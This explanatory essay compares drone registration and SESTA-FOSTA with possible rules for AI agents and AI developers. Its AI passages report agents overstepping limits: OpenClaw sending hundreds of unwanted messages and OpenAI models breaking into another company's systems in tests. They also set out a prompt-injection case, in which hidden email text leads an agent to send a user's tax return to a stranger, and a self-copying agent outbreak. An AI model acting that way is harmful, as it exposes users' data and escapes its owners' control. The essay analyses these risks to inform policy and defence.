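In 2021 the FAA added a requirement called Remote ID, which it describes as a "digital license plate" for drones. GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, explains the system:

1. During flight, the drone uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast an identifier, its position, altitude and speed, and the operator's position. Owners of older drones can attach a module that sends the takeoff point instead of the operator's position.
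2. Anyone within radio range can receive this message on a phone or another receiver.
3. The message does not include the owner's name. To get it, police must match the identifier to the FAA's registry, which is closed to the public.

Hobbyists without the equipment may fly only at approved sites, which numbered 2,655 at the end of 2025. The FAA had also proposed requiring drones to report over the internet, which would have let officials follow them from anywhere, but it dropped the idea as impractical.

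Full enforcement began in March 2024, but police still could not look up owners themselves and had to ask one of 25 FAA agents. The agents typically answered within 48 hours, while most hobby drones can stay in the air for less than an hour. By January 2026 the FAA had built a lookup system, and in March it showed police an app for reading registration data, according to GAO. The Department of Homeland Security had still not completed the plan GAO had requested for its own app.

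Remote ID misses several groups of drones. Drones of 250 grams or less are exempt if people fly them only for recreation, and the Chinese manufacturer DJI designed its popular Mini models to weigh just under that limit. The FAA estimates that Americans had about 885,000 drones in this weight class in 2025. Homebuilt drones might not broadcast anything, and a smuggler can leave the module off. Justice Department officials told GAO that a missing signal might still help them pick out drones with a criminal purpose, but it is weak evidence while so many harmless drones don't broadcast either.

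### Gatwick, New Jersey and foreign-made drones

On the evening of December 19, 2018, people at London's Gatwick airport reported drones near the runway. Repeated sightings kept the runway closed for most of the next day and a half. Airlines canceled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting about 140,000 passengers. Police arrested a local couple, released them without charge, and closed the investigation in September 2019 without finding a culprit. Nobody has published a verified photograph of the drones, so some people doubt there were any.

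In March 2019 the British government extended the no-fly zone around airports from one kilometer to about five. This did little to prevent another closure like Gatwick's, because flying a drone over the runway was already illegal. Registration and an online test became compulsory that November, but the government had legislated for them seven months before the Gatwick closure. Neither would have stopped someone determined to shut an airport. Gatwick also bought equipment to detect drones, which addressed a deeper weakness, because the airport had been unable to tell whether a reported drone was there.

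American officials had the same difficulty in late 2024, when people in New Jersey reported mysterious drones night after night. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips and thought about 100 deserved further investigation. In December federal agencies said people had seen lawful commercial, hobby and police drones, along with planes, helicopters and stars. The White House added in January 2025 that the FAA had authorized many of the drones for research and other purposes. Remote ID could have settled some of these reports within minutes, but local police still had no access to the FAA's database, according to Fox News. The FAA instead banned drones over parts of New Jersey for about a month.

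A year later the government acted on a different concern, that foreign manufacturers could collect data from drones or control them remotely. On December 22, 2025, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones. According to DroneXL (2026), a trade site that opposes the ban, DJI made more than 96 percent of the drones detected in an FAA-funded study, and the American company Skydio made about 1 percent. Owners may keep flying models the commission has already approved, so if DJI's drones are a security risk, the ban does not remove the risk from those already in use. DroneXL also objects that the government never carried out the security audit Congress had asked for.

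### Registrations, violations and fines

*Drone Registrations Have Soared to a Sky-High Milestone* (Vanian, 2018) reported 878,000 hobbyist registrations after two years. The total passed 1.66 million by the end of 2025, but most had lapsed. The FAA counted about 323,000 active hobbyists that year, down from 392,000 in 2024. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) gives 371,334, using a different count. Nobody knows what share of owners register, and the FAA's estimates of hobby drones in use range from 410,000 to 1.93 million.

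The study that found so many DJI drones, by the university research group ASSURE, used 166 Remote ID sensors at 64 locations. Most flights were slow, low and close to the pilot, but in areas where the FAA had mapped altitude limits, 58 percent of flights exceeded them. The sensors could detect only drones that broadcast Remote ID, so the pilots who flew too high were obeying the identification rule. Many may not have known about either rule, because new DJI drones broadcast automatically. DJI's software used to keep its drones out of restricted areas, but the company has removed that barrier. Requiring manufacturers to include one would probably prevent more dangerous flights than a registry does.

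The FAA rarely fines drone operators. The FAA (2026) announced penalties for 18 operations that broke the rules between 2023 and 2025, and action against eight pilots' licenses in 2025. The largest fine was $36,770, for flying near emergency aircraft during a wildfire. According to DroneXL, none of the people fined had registered their drones as required, so the FAA could not have found them through its registry. In April 2026 the FAA began a program called DETER, which offers eligible first-time offenders reduced penalties if they admit liability and give up their right to appeal.

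Dangerous encounters have continued. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024) cites more than 2,000 drone sightings near American airports since 2021. Pilots took evasive action in 63 incidents in 2021 and 2022, about twice the yearly rate in the Bard data. Four of those incidents involved commercial aircraft. However, the FAA estimates that the number of hobby drones grew from about 200,000 in 2014 to 1.69 million at the end of 2022, so the risk from each drone may well have fallen. The two incident counts come from different sources, and better drones could explain a fall in risk as easily as better rules could.

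The best argument for registration is that it reaches the people who cause most of the trouble. American police sort offending pilots into the "careless, clueless, or criminal", and industry representatives told GAO that most incidents involved the first two groups. Registration costs $5 every three years and puts these pilots in touch with the agency that makes the rules. Many hobbyists do cooperate. They made about 27 percent of the 688,716 automated authorizations to fly in controlled airspace that the FAA processed between January and November 2025. But this is not evidence that registration made anyone more careful, since careful people may be more willing to register.

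### OpenClaw

In November 2025 the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the agent now called OpenClaw, a free program that connects an AI model to a user's files, email and messaging apps. People usually run it on their own computers. By mid-March 2026 it had about 85,000 active copies in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*. Nearly a thousand people reportedly lined up at the Chinese company Tencent's headquarters to have engineers install it.

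OpenClaw's main security problem is that it combines the abilities to read messages from strangers, open private files and send information out. One researcher called this combination a "lethal trifecta", according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns*. If a user asks the agent to sort email, one message might contain hidden text telling it to find the user's tax return and send it to a stranger. The agent might obey, because AI models do not reliably distinguish their user's instructions from other text they read. The theft would fail if the agent lacked any one of the three abilities. Agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. One user said that OpenClaw had sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage.

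The South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun banned OpenClaw in early 2026. The OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks*, an AI-generated summary, mentions incidents of data exposure but states that no actual harm had been reported. The bans therefore seem to have been mostly precautionary. They were also narrow, because a company can make such rules only for its own staff and systems.

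In March 2026 Chinese government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, received notices telling staff not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Some notices also covered personal phones on company networks, while others only required staff to get approval first. Ordinary people could keep using the agent. The operators of a government security database advised them to give it as few permissions as possible, keep it away from administrator accounts and install only the official version.

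Other Chinese officials were encouraging people to use OpenClaw. A district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. By the time of the notices, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax had launched compatible tools. These tools could have the same weakness if they combined the same three abilities, but a ban on OpenClaw by name would not cover them. The advice about permissions applies to any agent and comes closer to addressing the root cause.

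The office bans were a reasonable response to data theft. They covered the places where a leak would do the most damage and left everyone else free to experiment. But they would do little against a rogue AI outbreak, which they were not meant to prevent.

### Drones and agents compared

Some American bills from 2026 would go further by requiring inventories or identities for AI agents. Drone registration and Remote ID show what such rules might achieve, but drones and agents differ in important ways.

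| | Hobby drone | Hobby AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Serial number and usually a radio signal | A name that the user can change, although a company hosting the model can see which customer is using it |
| Location | Usually within half a nautical mile of the pilot | On a home computer or a rented server in any country |
| Seizure | Police can confiscate it, and its battery soon runs out | The owner can delete one copy but may not control the others |
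| Copying | Somebody has to build each one | Anyone can copy the software within minutes |
| Source of the worst harm | A reckless or malicious pilot | For data theft, an attacker who hijacks the agent; for a rogue outbreak, possibly a company's own model |

The drone rules are most useful as a precedent for dealing with careless owners. A short online lesson about permissions could prevent some deleted files and stolen documents, just as the drone test may keep some beginners away from airports. Safe default settings would probably help more, because they also protect people who skip the lesson. For example, a developer could block an agent from sending files while it is reading messages from strangers.

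Identification would be much harder to enforce for AI agents than for drones. Remote ID depends on a few manufacturers building the transmitter into their drones, so most owners comply without doing anything. OpenClaw's users can edit its code and remove an identification feature. The closest equivalent to a drone manufacturer is the company that hosts the model, which can identify customers by their accounts and cut off their access. But no hosting company is involved if the agent uses an open-weight model on its owner's machine.

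Registration also depends on each machine staying under its owner's control. If a self-copying agent doubled in number every day, a single copy would become over 500,000 in 19 days, more than the number of hobbyists on the FAA's register. Most would be on the computers of people who never chose to run an agent. A registration number might lead investigators to the person who started the first copy, but it would not help them shut down the rest.

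A drone's danger depends largely on how its pilot flies it, but an AI agent's most dangerous abilities come mainly from its model, which the developer may have used internally for months before any hobbyist could. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during OpenAI's own tests, so registering hobbyists would not have prevented the break-in.

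## The 2018 US law against online sex trafficking and where the trade went

Congress passed a law against online sex trafficking in 2018. Together with the seizure of the largest advertising site, the law pushed much of the trade onto foreign websites, where American investigators could see less of it.

Federal law defines sex trafficking as commercial sex that involves force, fraud or coercion, or anyone under 18. Prostitution between consenting adults is also illegal in almost all of the United States, but mostly under state law. The two are hard to tell apart online. Justice Department officials said that ads rarely, if ever, indicate trafficking, according to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021). A rule against trafficking ads is therefore likely to affect prostitution ads in general.

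### Section 230 and the campaign against Backpage

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If a customer posts a libelous review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the customer but usually not the site. The protection never covered federal crimes or material that a site helped to create.

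In 2010 the classified-ad site Craigslist, then the market leader for commercial sex, closed its adult section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers moved to a rival, Backpage. By 2015 Backpage was earning $135 million a year, according to *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022). The paper also cites the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which said three quarters of the public's reports of suspected child sex trafficking came from Backpage ads.

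Backpage used Section 230 as a defense against victims who sued it. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case by three women whom traffickers had advertised on the site when they were minors. Officials pressed card companies to stop handling Backpage's payments. In early 2017, Senate investigators concluded that the company had knowingly hosted ads for trafficking victims. Backpage closed its adult section that January, but the ads moved to its dating pages.

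### What SESTA-FOSTA changed

The law's usual name, SESTA-FOSTA, combines the titles of a Senate bill and a House bill. It changed both criminal and civil law:

- It created a federal crime of running a website with intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or 25 if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards a contribution to sex trafficking.
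- It let states prosecute websites for conduct that would violate this provision or the older federal ban on sex trafficking.
- It removed Section 230 as a defense to some civil suits by trafficking victims, and let people injured by the more serious form of the new crime claim damages.

The new crime covers prostitution as well as trafficking, so a site that carried ads only from consenting adults could break the law.

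The order of events in 2018 matters because people often credit the law with closing Backpage.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 21 | Congress passes the law |
| March 23 | Craigslist removes its US personal ads |
| April 6 | Federal authorities seize Backpage |
| April 8 | The owner of CityXGuide registers several successor sites |
| April 11 | The president signs the law |

Prosecutors charged Backpage's executives under older laws on racketeering and money laundering. They could not have charged them with the new crime for their earlier conduct, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Senator John McCain, a sponsor of the 2018 law, had said that existing law protected Backpage from liability. The New Republic calls this untrue. McCain was right about many civil suits and state prosecutions, but federal prosecutors could already bring charges without the new law.

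### Prosecutions and lawsuits

GAO found at least 11 federal cases against people who controlled commercial sex sites between 2014 and 2020. Prosecutors charged the more serious form of the new crime in only one of them. They charged the basic form in a 2019 case, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count. Officials told GAO that the law was still new and that the older statutes worked well.

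The one case concerned CityXGuide, whose owner, Wilhan Martono, had registered a site called Backpage.co among others. He ran the business for more than two years, despite emails from police about trafficking and child exploitation. Advertisers could pay with Bitcoin or store gift cards, which he exchanged for dollars through a reseller. Martono pleaded guilty in 2021 and received 97 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *CityXGuide Owner Sentenced to 8+ Years in Prison* (2022). He also had to forfeit more than $15 million. The new law helped convict a serious offender, but the prospect of it had not discouraged him from starting the business.

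The Backpage case took much longer. In November 2023, a jury convicted Michael Lacey, one of the founders, and two other executives on some charges. In April 2024, the judge ruled that the evidence was insufficient on 50 counts against Lacey, 10 against Scott Spear and 18 against John Brunst (Brown, 2024). The court later sentenced Lacey to five years and Spear to ten (Justice Department, *Three Owners of Notorious Prostitution Website Backpage Sentenced*). They appealed, and FIRE, EFF and other groups supported them (*Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression*, 2025).

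Victims have gained less from the law than its supporters hoped. By March 2021 GAO had found only one claim for damages under the new criminal provision, a $26 million claim that the court dismissed. Other victims sued under the older federal trafficking law, now that Section 230 was a weaker defense. But in 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled in a case against Reddit that a website must itself have knowingly taken part in or benefited from trafficking, and that it was not enough that the company should have known what its users were doing. Salesforce, which had sold software to Backpage, initially defeated a victim's suit, but another appeals court revived it in 2023.

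### The constitutional challenge

The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for sexual freedom, and several other plaintiffs argued that the law violated the First Amendment. They feared that its phrase "promote or facilitate" could cover safety advice for sex workers or arguments for legalizing prostitution. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States* (2023) but read the phrase narrowly, as requiring an intent to aid or abet prostitution. In *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA* (2023), the foundation welcomed the court's statement that the law does not cover speech that "discusses, educates, or informs about prostitution".

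EFF, which represented the challengers, thought the court's narrower reading would protect many speakers but leave online companies uncertain. The 2023 ruling left SESTA-FOSTA in force and does not bind federal courts elsewhere, although a Texas judge had also rejected Martono's argument that the law was vague and overbroad. The ruling came five years after Craigslist removed its personal ads, and it could not undo the decisions companies had already made.

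### Where the advertising went

Zeng and colleagues used daily ad counts from 14 popular sites, covering November 2017 to October 2018, to measure what happened after Craigslist's personals and Backpage closed. The total number of ads fell immediately, then returned to near its old level within six months.

To check whether the closures had caused the growth elsewhere, the researchers compared 153 cities. If users were moving to other sites, those sites should have grown more in cities that had more Backpage and Craigslist ads per resident before the closures, and they did. By the seventh month, each ad lost from the two closed sites had led to about 0.73 new ads elsewhere. Roughly three quarters of the increase went to sites outside American jurisdiction.

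Sites could easily move abroad. Doublelist.com changed its registration from an American address to Paris in March 2018, and tryst.link moved to Britain in August. Google searches for phrases such as "Backpage alternative site" rose sharply in late April. The replacement sites looked much like the old ones, with ads sorted by American city.

The figure of 0.73 could be too low, because the 14 sites did not include all the social media and messaging apps that sellers also used. It could also be too high, because GAO heard that spam and scams increased on advertising sites after Backpage closed, and without one dominant site, sellers may have posted the same offer in several places. But the main finding, that much of the market quickly reappeared abroad, is consistent with what Justice Department officials told GAO.

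### What investigators lost

According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau's ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators decreased significantly after Backpage closed. Agents knew how the site worked, and the company generally answered legal requests for information. Foreign operators may ignore such requests. Investigators must then ask another government for help, which can take months or years.

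Payments also became harder to trace. The 27 sites that GAO examined in November 2020 accepted various combinations of bank cards, virtual currency, gift cards and other methods. Traffickers made more use of social media and dating apps, some of which encrypt messages or delete them soon after people read them. These apps have many legitimate users, so the relevant messages are harder to find than on a site devoted to escort ads.

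GAO could not separate the effects of the Backpage seizure from those of the law, because they came five days apart. The FBI's finding is therefore evidence about closing a cooperative site, whatever law the government uses. Backpage's cooperation does not excuse what it did for its advertisers, but prosecutors who close such a site will probably lose a source of evidence.

### Violence against women

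Opponents of SESTA-FOSTA argued that online ads let sex workers screen clients and avoid working on the street. Their best-known evidence came from Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2017), in *Craigslist’s Effect on Violence Against Women*. Craigslist had opened its erotic services section in different cities at different times, so the researchers could compare how homicide rates changed after it arrived. They estimated that the section had reduced killings of women by 17.4 percent. A 2019 draft lowered the estimate to 10 percent. The published version, *Did Craigslist’s Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (2024), estimates that killings of women fell by 12 to 18 percent and reported rapes by 7 to 9 percent.

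Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat (2019) object in *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?* that these figures cover all women, because the records seldom show whether a victim sold sex. They cite an estimate that 2.7 percent of murdered women were in the sex trade. The cities in the 2019 draft had 1,754 killings of women in the year before the section opened, so a 10 percent reduction would mean about 175 fewer killings a year. But 2.7 percent of 1,754 is only 47. Even if Craigslist had prevented every killing of a sex worker, that would not explain the whole reduction unless the 2.7 percent estimate is much too low.

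This is a strong objection to the size of the effect. The critics' argument that homicide was already falling for other reasons is weaker, because the researchers compared cities over time and found no similar drop in killings of men or killings by intimate partners. Feifer and colleagues also point out that women can suffer serious violence without being murdered. In a Chicago study they cite, half of the women in escort services reported forced sex, so working indoors was far from safe.

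Zeng and colleagues looked for harm after the 2018 closures, using the same comparison of cities as they had for advertising.

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Reported sex trafficking cases | −2.5% |
| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% |
| Killings of women | −1.6% |
| Reported rapes | +2.0% |

None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute this to sex workers and clients having moved to other sites. That would be consistent with Craigslist having made women safer, since most of them could still advertise online. But judging by the study's standard errors, killings of women could have risen or fallen by about 20 percent. The study covers only nine months after the closures, and its trafficking figures depend on the cases that police, charities and reporters found.

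Goldman (2022), in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, adds that the study ignores male sex workers and many other physical, emotional and financial harms. Surveys can ask directly about harms that murder statistics miss. Blunt and Wolf (2020), in *Erased*, a survey led by sex workers, reported that the loss of Backpage and the new law had exposed people to more violence and taken away tools they used to stay safe. But nobody has a list of sex workers from which to draw a random sample. People with strong objections to the law may be more likely to answer, and people under a trafficker's control are probably the least likely. The survey is therefore better evidence that the harm occurred than of how common it was.

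### The supporters' case

According to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021), supporters promised that the law would give police better tools against websites used for commercial sex. Senator Rob Portman, its main Senate sponsor, praised the first guilty plea in the CityXGuide case. The crime created by the law allows longer sentences than the racketeering and money laundering laws usually do, and prosecutors can charge it alongside them. The benefit is real but modest, since prosecutors were already winning cases without it.

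Supporters could also point to the large initial fall in advertising. A few months with fewer ads may have spared some people from abuse, but the recovery makes it hard to claim a lasting reduction. The case for better access to courts is mixed, because removing the Section 230 defense gave victims a chance to be heard, but they still had to prove what a website knew.

The best-supported claim is that fear of liability under the law deterred US companies. Craigslist removed its personals two days after Congress voted, and sites such as CityVibe and Escorts in College closed within days. That fear also made the response overbroad, because Craigslist's personals had served people looking for ordinary dates as well as those selling sex. Operators who were willing to break the law or move abroad had much less reason to stop.

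Supporters can also argue, without relying on prosecutions, that a convenient public market may attract more buyers and sellers, including traffickers. Zeng and colleagues cite research that found 17.6 percent more prostitution cases after Craigslist entered a city. If closing sites permanently shrank the market, some loss of police information might be acceptable. The 2018 closures did not test this well because the market recovered quickly.

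### Measuring a harm that has moved

When a harm becomes less visible, recorded cases can fall because investigators find a smaller share of the actual cases. Suppose a state has 1,000 trafficking victims and police find 20 percent of them, or 200. After a large site closes, there are 900 victims, but police find only 10 percent, or 90. Recorded cases have fallen by 55 percent and actual cases by 10 percent, while the number of victims police have not found has risen from 800 to 810.

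A government therefore needs to measure detection as well as the harm. It could track how long police take to identify someone in an ad and how many requests for records go unanswered. It should count activity across old and new channels, as Zeng and colleagues did, and look for evidence that depends on neither, such as how many victims seek help from hospitals and shelters. It has to start measuring before the rule takes effect to have a baseline. The same applies to AI agents, because investigators would lose hosting companies' account records if a ban, or a law making developers liable, drove users from company-hosted models to open-weight models on private machines.

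Acting against one or two large sites is especially likely to move a harm without reducing it much. Zeng and colleagues cite similar results for illegal drug markets and pirated films. They also cite cases in which governments did better by acting against many drug sellers without closing the market, or by blocking many piracy sites at once. They suggest that internet providers could block sex trafficking sites too, including foreign ones, but acknowledge that nobody knows whether this would work. Goldman thinks it would only scatter the ads again and add the usual problems of site blocking. Pursuing sellers while a site stays open preserves the evidence, but the site's owners keep profiting from the ads until the police finish.

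## Why emergency rules fall on weak groups and how incumbents gain

Congress passed SESTA-FOSTA despite warnings from sex workers and their allies that it would put people in danger. When Google and other companies objected to export controls on hacking tools, the US government agreed to renegotiate them. Since 1971, scholars have published several theories about why some groups are harmed by new rules while others avoid them or even benefit. The theories overlap, but each makes a testable prediction.

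### Seven theories

Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that keeps new firms out is worth more to an influential industry than cash from the government, because new firms would soon enter to claim a share of the cash. Customers seldom fight back, because each loses only a little.

Stigler predicted that every industry powerful enough to use the government would try to control entry. He tested a related idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads lost business to trucks mainly on short journeys, and the limits tended to be stricter where the average rail journey was short. It would count against the theory if powerful industries often ended up with rules that hurt them. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five main weaknesses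 in Stigler's article.

People now call this process "regulatory capture", although Stigler's article never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Capture can happen without bribery. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) mention subtler routes, such as regulators knowing less than the firms they regulate and officials moving between government and industry.

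In 1972 the sociologist Stanley Cohen published *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, about fights between two British youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at seaside resorts in the 1960s. Newspapers exaggerated the damage and treated it as a sign of wider decay. The police and courts cracked down, which gave the newspapers more to report. Cohen called the young people "folk devils", meaning a recognizable group that comes to represent a society's fears. His account predicts that alarm will exceed the measurable harm, so it would be wrong about any scare in which the early reports proved accurate.

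*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes an alliance between people with moral aims and people with commercial ones. Baptists want bars to close on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, want the same law because it shuts down their competitors. Regulators are content too, because the law is easy to administer. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had noticed that officials like simple, uniform rules, which leave them fewer decisions to get wrong. His theory predicts that a rule with both kinds of supporter will be hard to repeal, and that a moral campaign that profits nobody will achieve less.

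The economic historian Robert Higgs compared government growth to a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Governments take on new powers in a war or depression and give up some of them afterwards, but they end up with more power than they would otherwise have had. Agencies defend their new powers, and the public gets used to them. Higgs would be wrong if emergency powers usually ended with the emergency.

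Political scientists Schneider and Ingram (1993) proposed in *Social Construction of Target Populations* that a group's public image, as well as its power, affects how officials treat it. Officials can safely punish an unpopular group with few votes and little money because the group cannot retaliate and other voters approve.

| | Favorable image | Unfavorable image |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful | Business, scientists: too few burdens | The rich, big unions: mostly symbolic burdens |
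| Weak | Children, mothers: too many burdens | Criminals, drug addicts: far too many burdens |

Officials can usually choose which group to target. To reduce infant deaths, a government could pay for the care of pregnant women, make companies cut pollution, or prosecute women who take drugs while pregnant. Schneider and Ingram predict that if several groups are connected to a problem, the weak and unpopular one will bear more than its share of the burden.

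In *Social Construction and Policy Design*, Pierce, Siddiki and colleagues found 111 empirical applications of this theory published between 1993 and 2013. But in Lieberman, Ingram and Schneider's exchange *Social Construction (Continued)*, Lieberman called its reasoning circular. A group's bad image is supposed to produce harsh laws, which are then supposed to worsen its image. A fair test has to establish what people thought of a group before the law passed. Nearly 25 years after the theory appeared, Kreitzer and Smith observed in *Reproducible and Replicable* that nobody had systematically checked whether people agree about which groups belong in which category.

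Alarm can also reinforce itself. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the finding that people judge a danger more likely when examples come easily to mind. People who know little about a risk adopt the beliefs of those around them. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. As more people talk about the danger, it becomes easier to remember and seems even more likely. Activists, companies and officials can start such a cascade deliberately. A cascade may do good, because some serious problems get no attention until somebody raises the alarm. The theory predicts that demand for rules will follow publicity more closely than harm, as complaints about product tampering did after the Tylenol murders.

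Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that people who picture a frightening outcome give little thought to how likely it is. In one experiment he discussed, people typically offered $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of an electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. If he is right, officials will not calm the public much by showing that a risk is small. He added in *Precautions against What?* (2005) that every precaution creates hazards of its own. The extra road deaths caused by airport screening are an example.

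### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

A rule can favor large firms even if nobody designed it to. Suppose two AI developers each keep 10 percent of their revenue as profit. A new safety rule then requires every AI developer to pay $500,000 a year for an outside audit, record-keeping and legal advice, and to spend 1 percent of its revenue on monitoring how customers use its models.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
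|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Profit before the rule | $500,000 | $500 million |
| Fixed cost | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Monitoring cost | $50,000 | $50 million |
| Total cost as a share of revenue | 11% | 1.01% |
| Profit after the rule | −$50,000 | $449.5 million |

The large developer pays about 92 times as much but remains very profitable, while the small one now loses money. A hobbyist who gives away a model has no revenue to cover the $500,000.

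The large developer may still oppose the rule. It earns 9 cents on each extra dollar of sales after paying for monitoring, so it would have to take over the customers of more than 110 such rivals to recover the $50.5 million the rule costs it. If the rule imposed only the fixed cost, the customers of a single failed rival would be enough to recover it. Incumbents therefore have most to gain from rules that cost every firm the same amount, such as a flat license fee or a long application.

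Economists have seen rules with good aims burden small firms more than large ones. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's examples. Established drug companies can handle the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far better than small ones, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Fixed penalties have a similar effect. A California copyright bill, A.B. 412, would fine AI developers up to $1,000 a day per violation. EFF, which opposes the bill, warns that accidental lapses could put small developers at enormous financial risk. One violation lasting a year could cost $365,000, which is 7.3 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $5 million and 0.0073 percent for one that earns $5 billion.

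Lawmakers can exempt small firms. If the imaginary rule applied only above $10 million in revenue, the small developer would pay nothing, but a firm just above that threshold would owe about $600,000, or 60 percent of its profit. A fee that rose gradually with revenue would avoid this jump.

Politicians often favor small firms. Stigler noted that under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8 percent. His theory is about industries shutting out newcomers and does not imply that the biggest firm always wins.

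### How the theories fit the historical cases

Teenage hackers, sex workers and independent security researchers fit Schneider and Ingram's theory well. The 1984 anti-hacking law punished intruders but placed no duties on companies whose passwords were easy to guess. Rules on hacking tools provide a better test because they affected both strong and weak groups. Small German projects closed or moved abroad, while the American government changed its draft rule after large companies complained. Power was not the only difference between the two cases, because the American government had asked for comments before its rule took effect.

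Drone hobbyists are a less clear example of emergency rules falling on a weak group. They had to register, while the manufacturer DJI was free to remove the software that kept its drones out of restricted airspace. But registration cost only $5, and hobbyists had enough influence in 2012 to win an exemption from Congress.

The alarm over hackers also resembles a moral panic and an availability cascade. *WarGames* made a rare event easy to imagine, and the 414s gave reporters a recognizable group to write about. But Congress mostly revived an older bill, so public alarm explains the law's timing better than its contents.

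Most of the theories have more difficulty explaining the Montreal Protocol, because it restricted some of the world's largest chemical companies. DuPont had long resisted controls, so even if it expected to profit from replacements for CFCs, as a follower of Stigler could argue, it seems to have adapted to a rule it would once have preferred to avoid. Yandle's theory fits better, because environmental concern and commercial interest eventually supported the same policy. Schneider and Ingram also acknowledge that officials need a believable connection between a target and a goal. Because so few companies made CFCs, officials would have had difficulty blaming anyone weaker.

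An alliance like the one Yandle describes opposed the Clipper chip, a government plan that was defeated. Civil liberties groups objected on principle, and software companies wanted to sell strong encryption. Such alliances can evidently stop rules as well as create them, although Clipper had enough other weaknesses that it might have failed anyway.

Encryption export controls fit Stigler's theory less well. Software companies disliked them, but intelligence agencies kept them in place for years. The theory is mostly about what industries want from the government, and less about what agencies want for themselves.

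The evidence for Higgs's ratchet is mixed, since some of the PATRIOT Act's powers lasted and others did not. Sunset clauses helped end the bulk collection of telephone records and the assault weapons ban, so whether a rule lasts depends partly on how lawmakers write it. A rule that lasts is not necessarily a mistake, as the Tylenol packaging rule shows.

### Do AI firms want rules that hurt open-weight rivals?

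In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at much lower cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models. On July 24, a group of 77 organizations signed a letter defending such models, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The letter's leading supporter was Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, whose company sells chips to people who run open and closed models alike. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

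David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. He thinks the company is using fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). The accusers can point out that Anthropic sells access to closed models and has released no open-weight ones, as Techdirt notes. It has also asked for mandatory tests before release and for action against distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, has also warned that rules promoted by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. His criticism is somewhat more credible because such an oligopoly might make his own shares more valuable.

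A ban would also hurt firms that build products on other people's models. In ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), the head of the Little Tech Association, which represents startups, called a ban an "existential threat" to hundreds of companies.

In a post published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban. He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition but not stop criminals or hostile governments. He wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. Amodei replied to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker in a later post, which Kahn quotes. He said Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported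 exempt firms with low revenue or training spending.

These exemptions answer the charge about startups better than the charge about open-weight rivals. A model like Kimi K3 competes with Anthropic's because it is highly capable, so it would have to take the tests. Its developer might also find them harder to pass, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, while a company that hosts its own model can add filters and watch for misuse. The same test could therefore keep more open models than closed ones off the market. That would help Anthropic commercially, but it would also be justified if the dangers were real, whatever Amodei's motives.

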